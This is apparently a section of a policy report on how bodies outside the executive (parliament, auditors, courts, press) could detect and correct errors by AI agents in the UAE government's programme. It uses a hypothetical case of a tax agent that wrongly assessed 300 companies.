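Suppose the tax auditing agent treated owners' loans as sales at 300 companies, and the furniture importer in Sharjah is one of three that complained. The tax authority could correct all 300 assessments and announce the mistake, or it could settle with the three and say nothing. If it says nothing, the other 297 companies depend on someone outside the authority to discover the mistake.

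The programme's checks, including the entity teams, the control tower and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, are inside the government. They may be strict, but the people who run them ultimately answer to the Cabinet and can keep their findings private. A government is answerable to others when a body it does not direct can choose what to examine, get the files, publish its findings and bring about consequences. Few bodies in any country can do all of this alone.

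### The Federal National Council

The Federal National Council is the closest thing the UAE has to a parliament. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint 20 of its 40 members, and an electoral college elects the other 20. The rulers also decide who belongs to the college, which consisted of about 399,000 citizens at the 2023 election.

Under articles 92 and 93 of the constitution, ministers must answer questions from the council's members, and the council may debate any general federal subject and make recommendations. The Cabinet can stop a debate by telling the council that the debate is contrary to the country's highest interests. It can also reject a recommendation, but must give reasons. The council cannot dismiss a minister.

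A member could therefore ask the finance minister, who chairs the tax authority's board, how many companies the agent had wrongly assessed, but would first have to suspect a fault. A public answer would alert the 297 companies, even though the council could not order a refund.

The council normally debates federal bills before they become law, although the president can issue a law over its objections if the Supreme Council agrees. For decree-laws, article 113 only requires the government to notify the council after the rulers have approved them. Members therefore had no formal opportunity, before the government issued the AI decree-law, to amend it, for example by defining a "substantial role" for AI or adding a right to human review.

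The council had taken an interest in AI before the federal programme began. HiDubai Focus' *FNC Adopts Recommendations on AI for Governance and Innovation* describes a session at which the council recommended updating data protection legislation and creating rules for classifying, storing and exchanging government data that would balance transparency with confidentiality. These rules would help an outsider inspect an agent's records, but the council was not investigating any particular system, and its recommendations also covered support for start-ups.

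The council uses AI itself. In April 2026 its secretary general described smart systems for session transcripts and AI tools for research, according to Aletihad's *FNC Secretary General highlights UAE leadership in parliamentary AI integration* (2026). Members who use such tools may ask ministers better questions about them, though transcribing a debate is very different from auditing an AI tax agent.

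### The state audit body

Article 136 of the constitution provides for an independent department to audit the federal government's accounts. This department, now called the UAE Accountability Authority, also investigates financial and administrative violations, and it reports to the president instead of the Cabinet. Its auditors can open a federal entity's files without waiting for a complaint, so they could find all 300 companies.

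In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. The problems included poor control over how the algorithms performed, possible bias, and weak protection against unauthorised access. The court published the results and named the bodies responsible. An audit of the UAE's first four agents could use a similar method and also check whether officials read the files they approve.

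The programme's announced structure includes no role for the Accountability Authority, though it may not need one, since its general powers already cover federal entities. The Authority is in a stronger position to scrutinise a ministry than to scrutinise the country's leadership. Its auditors report to the president, and according to Dubai Media Office, he directed the strategy to move half of government to agents. They could still criticise how a ministry carried out the strategy, and the president would have a reason to listen if he wants it to work.

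### The courts as an institution

Unlike the Federal National Council, courts can annul a decision, but only after someone brings a case. If the importer sues over its own assessment, the judge has no general duty to look for the other 299 companies. A judgment is also not formally binding in later cases under UAE law, though lower courts usually follow the Federal Supreme Court.

Under article 99 of the constitution, a court hearing a case can also refer a law to the Federal Supreme Court to decide whether it is constitutional. This could allow a challenge to part of the AI decree-law itself. It would be a slow way to settle what the law means, and it depends on a claimant willing to continue after the ministry has offered to correct the mistake.

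Article 94 of the constitution guarantees judges' independence, and the government cites such guarantees when others question that independence. Gabriela Knaul, then the United Nations special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, visited the country in 2014 and reported in 2015 that the executive had too much influence over the judiciary. She was also concerned about the job security of foreign judges, many of whom work on renewable contracts. Her report is more than ten years old, and she was especially concerned about state security cases. Judges face much less pressure in an ordinary tax dispute, but the pressure would be greater in a case that could stop a flagship agent across the whole government.

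### The press

Journalists can connect cases that look unrelated. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring model. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws worked with two members of parliament to uncover much of the affair. A parliamentary committee reported on it in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Independent courts alone had not protected the parents, because the country's highest administrative court supported the tax authority's harsh reading of the law until October 2019.

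A UAE journalist who tried to do the same would risk prosecution. Article 52 of the 2021 cybercrime law makes it an offence to spread false news online or information that contradicts official announcements. The minimum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of AED 100,000. The government can reasonably argue that false rumours cause harm, particularly in an emergency. But if a ministry announced that its agent was right 99 per cent of the time, and a reporter collected evidence of a much higher error rate, the reporter would have to consider whether publishing it was a crime. The reporter also couldn't always prove the figure, because the ministry would have the files.

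Reporters Without Borders ranked the UAE 164th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025. Some of the country's newspapers also have ties to the government. *The National* belongs to International Media Investments. When that company tried to buy the *Telegraph*, the British press reported that it was owned by Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the Agentic AI Project. *Aletihad* is a state newspaper in Abu Dhabi, and *Al Bayan* and *Emarat Al Youm* belong to the Dubai government's media company.

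These papers print some critical questions, as in Nidal Al Tunaiji's October column in Al Bayan, but most of their coverage of the programme is supportive. The National's May editorial, *The UAE is on a journey* (2026), calls the two-year timetable "ambitious" and welcomes it as a chance to "see what works and what doesn't". It does not mention appeals or say who outside the government would judge what had worked.

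### Who has commented on the programme

Much of the expert commentary comes from people who sell AI systems or advice about them. Their advice may still be good, since they know how such projects fail, but they tend to recommend work that someone would have to pay for.

In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* reported that rules on AI in the Gulf states were often stronger on paper than in daily operation. Its main source, Aben Pagar, heads digital risk consulting at Konexo. He wants every AI system to have a named owner, and people to be able to challenge decisions that AI influences. The article's other source, Nasser Ali Khasawneh, is a partner at Eversheds Sutherland, the law firm that Konexo is part of, so the two are not independent of each other.

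Pagar usefully distinguishes between a policy and an operational control. A policy might require officials to read each refusal before approving it. A ministry could turn this into an operational control by having its software lock the "approve" button until the official has opened the evidence. An auditor can test the lock in a minute, but would need to observe officials for weeks to learn whether they follow the written policy.

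Ranjan, an analyst at the market research company IDC, told Computer Weekly that governments should decide in advance which decisions a system may make alone, which need human review and which must be led by people. He also called for ongoing audits, because bias is a particular concern in a multilingual population. A test on Arabic and English documents, for example, could miss an agent's mistakes with a bank letter in Urdu.

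In August, Deloitte partners said that every action by an agent should be auditable and that officials should remain accountable. Their firm sells such services, and they were discussing Abu Dhabi's government, not the federal one (Al Hammadi, *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*). According to Al Jundi, the consultancy Capgemini worked with the World Economic Forum on the Forum's report presenting the UAE as a model. The favourable experts in *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) include someone from WebEngage, a software company.

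Sellers sometimes ask for more human oversight than the law requires. Zhang, an expert quoted in Aletihad (2026), says that any high-stakes transaction involving payments, legal rights or sensitive data must have a strict "human-in-the-loop" safeguard. The AI decree-law, as summarised, appears to allow automatic refusals under fixed rules, so it would not meet Zhang's standard.

Other commentators are close to the government. Sumaya Al Hajeri, a fellow of the UAE's National Experts Program, told Aletihad (2026) that rules on AI help innovation and that agents make oversight and accountability more important. Aisha Bin Bishr, who used to run Dubai's digital government office, argues in *Mira is a milestone* (2026) that people must control their AI agents. Writing about Abu Dhabi's programme, Al Naqbi (2026) argues in *We need AI to make government more human, not less* that AI will free employees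 for more complex work with people.

Participants at a round table held by ORF Middle East, a think tank, wanted legislation and regulatory frameworks in place before large-scale deployment. The UAE's first four agents came before the decree-law, but they are arguably a pilot, so the government can argue the law came before most of the rollout. That argument also depends on the Cabinet issuing its general controls soon.

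### A hazard, not an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news of harm from AI. It classes an event as an incident if harm has happened and as a hazard if harm is only plausible. The monitor's entry *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* classes the plan as a hazard and lists mismanagement, violations of rights and disruption to services as possible harms.

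An AI system wrote the explanation in the OECD monitor's entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its own views, so the entry isn't an official finding against the UAE. The five articles behind it date from 23 April, before the government had launched any of the four agents, so it is also no evidence of how they have performed.

The monitor also depends on the press. If an agent wrongly taxed 300 companies, the entry could remain a hazard rather than become an incident unless a newspaper reported the error. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety in a country where journalists risk prosecution for contradicting officials.

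### Public trust and reasons for it

In her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people need to place trust well, which requires being able to judge whether someone deserves it. High trust is good when an agent is reliable, but it makes an unreliable agent more dangerous because fewer people check its work.

In the 2023 Edelman Trust Barometer, an online survey of about 1,150 people per country in November 2022, 86 per cent of respondents in the UAE trusted the government to do what is right, one of the highest figures of any country surveyed. Microsoft estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the UAE used AI in the second half of 2025, more than in any other country. Both companies have interests here, since Edelman is a public relations firm that has worked for UAE state clients and Microsoft is one of the programme's partners. Neither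 figure measures trust in government AI agents, which did not yet exist in their present form.

Respondents may also be cautious about criticising a government. Robinson and Tannenberg tested this in China in 2019 with a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. One group's list includes an extra statement supporting the government, so the difference between the groups' averages gives the share of people who agree with it. Support was about 25 percentage points higher when people were asked directly. The gap may be different in the UAE, but subtracting 25 points from the Edelman figure would still leave 61 per cent.

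A survey of specialists by the software company Dataiku is less reassuring. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Governance Will Define the UAE’s Global Leadership Ambitions* discusses it under the heading "The UAE Is Deploying AI It Cannot Explain". The survey has its own weaknesses, since it had 100 responses, all from data leaders, and Dataiku sells tools for managing AI.

Trust was also the main subject of a panel at a World Economic Forum event in October. According to Sky News Arabia, officials, experts and investors warned that the success of agentic AI would depend on a system of trust that keeps people at the centre of decisions. The investors presumably have money in the technology. The next day, The National's editorial *Why trust in AI is hard to earn and easy to lose* (2026) argued that AI's lasting value depends on improving people's lives without losing their confidence.

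Najwa Aaraj calls for "proof, not promises" from AI agents in the title of a Fortune commentary (Aaraj, 2026, *Technology Innovation Institute*). She heads that institute, an Abu Dhabi government research body that develops AI. One kind of proof is verifiable execution, which uses cryptography to let an outsider confirm that a particular program ran on particular data. Some methods do this without showing the outsider the data, which would suit tax files. Verifiable execution would not prove that the program's rule was lawful, so Robodebt could have passed such a test even though its rule was unlawful.

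### The government's case

The best argument for relying on the government is that it can correct a fault quickly once its leaders know about it. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) describes a royal family whose control of government and business allows changes that a democracy could not copy. With the same control, leaders could stop an agent in every ministry on the day they learn of a serious fault. Australia took more than four years to stop Robodebt's unlawful income averaging, despite having a free press, an elected parliament and independent courts.

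The UAE's leaders have also publicly penalised poor service. In 2019, after an evaluation of 600 federal service centres, Sheikh Mohammed published a list of the five best and five worst and ordered that the managers of the worst ones be replaced.

The phased rollout and continuous assessment give the government time to find problems. The Week (2026), an Indian magazine, describes an approach that emphasises human capability and accountability rather than simply handing decisions to machines. On this view, a government with high public trust, experience of digital services and a direct interest in their success needs less outside supervision than its critics suppose.

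Much of this is persuasive, but leaders can correct only the faults they hear about. A wrong tax assessment is harder to notice than a queue at a service centre, because it looks just like a correct one. The officials who find such an error may also have an adoption target to meet, which gives them a reason to keep bad news from the Cabinet. Outside bodies would give the leadership information that doesn't depend on those officials.

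### The critics' case

Critics can point out that nobody outside the executive can easily force it to disclose an agent's mistakes. The Federal National Council has no files of its own, courts hear one case at a time, and the auditors report to the president. The World Bank's governance indicators reflect this imbalance, placing the UAE well above the world average for government effectiveness and well below it for voice and accountability, which covers free expression and citizens' part in choosing their government.

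The people most affected may also be reluctant to complain. Roughly nine in ten residents are not citizens, so they can't vote for the Federal National Council, and most need the government to renew their right to live in the country. A foreign accountant wrongly fined AED 2,000 might decide that paying is safer than arguing with the government that will consider her next visa application.

It is hard to know how common this is. Foreign workers in the UAE file many thousands of complaints about pay and conditions each year, so fear doesn't silence everyone. But those complaints are against employers, and the government handles them as a third party. Human rights organisations cite much graver cases, including a 2024 mass trial in which the court convicted government critics of terrorism offences and sentenced 43 people to life in prison. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International called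 the trial unfair, while UAE officials said the court had respected the defendants' rights. The trial is little evidence of the risk of disputing a fine, though people who follow the news may not separate the two.

The government can reply that the National Human Rights Institution, which it created under a 2021 law, can receive complaints. Anonymous complaints would also help. They work better for reporting that an agent misreads a type of document than for asking to correct one person's fine, because the authority can test the agent without knowing who noticed the problem.

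Fox News reports that unnamed critics think the pace of the rollout leaves little room for error. A fault in a shared system could affect every ministry before any outside body has looked at it.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can learn quite a lot about the programme's plans from official sources. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* links to the practical guide for entities, though only in Arabic. There is much less information about results. The right-hand column below lists what is missing from the main official announcements. Individual entities may have published some of it separately.

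| Subject | Published | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of use | The 50 per cent target and the first four federal agents | A register of agents, with the tasks and powers of each |
| Law | An official summary of the AI decree-law | The full text and the Cabinet's general controls |
| Accuracy | Targets for improvement | The error rate before and after agents took over |
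| Speed | Some ministries' figures for time saved | The time to a final outcome, including grievances |
| Monitoring | The existence of the control tower | Its audit results |
| Complaints | The general rules on grievances | The number about agents, and how many succeeded |

A public register would be the easiest to produce, since each entity must already assess its systems. The Netherlands has had a public register of government algorithms since December 2022. Dutch public bodies write their own entries, and some are short or missing, but a journalist or lawyer can at least see that a listed system exists and ask about it.

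Complaint figures need more care because they miss more of an agent's mistakes when people are reluctant to complain. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1,000 wrong, an error rate of 1 per cent. If one in ten of the people affected complains and the authority upholds 80 of those 100 grievances, it will record only 80 mistakes, or 0.08 per cent.

A blind recheck of random files avoids this problem. The Accountability Authority could organise one with officials from another entity and publish the result. Rechecking 2,000 of the agent's decisions would turn up about 20 wrong ones. If several of those involved owners' loans, the auditors could ask the tax authority to search for the rest of the 300 companies.
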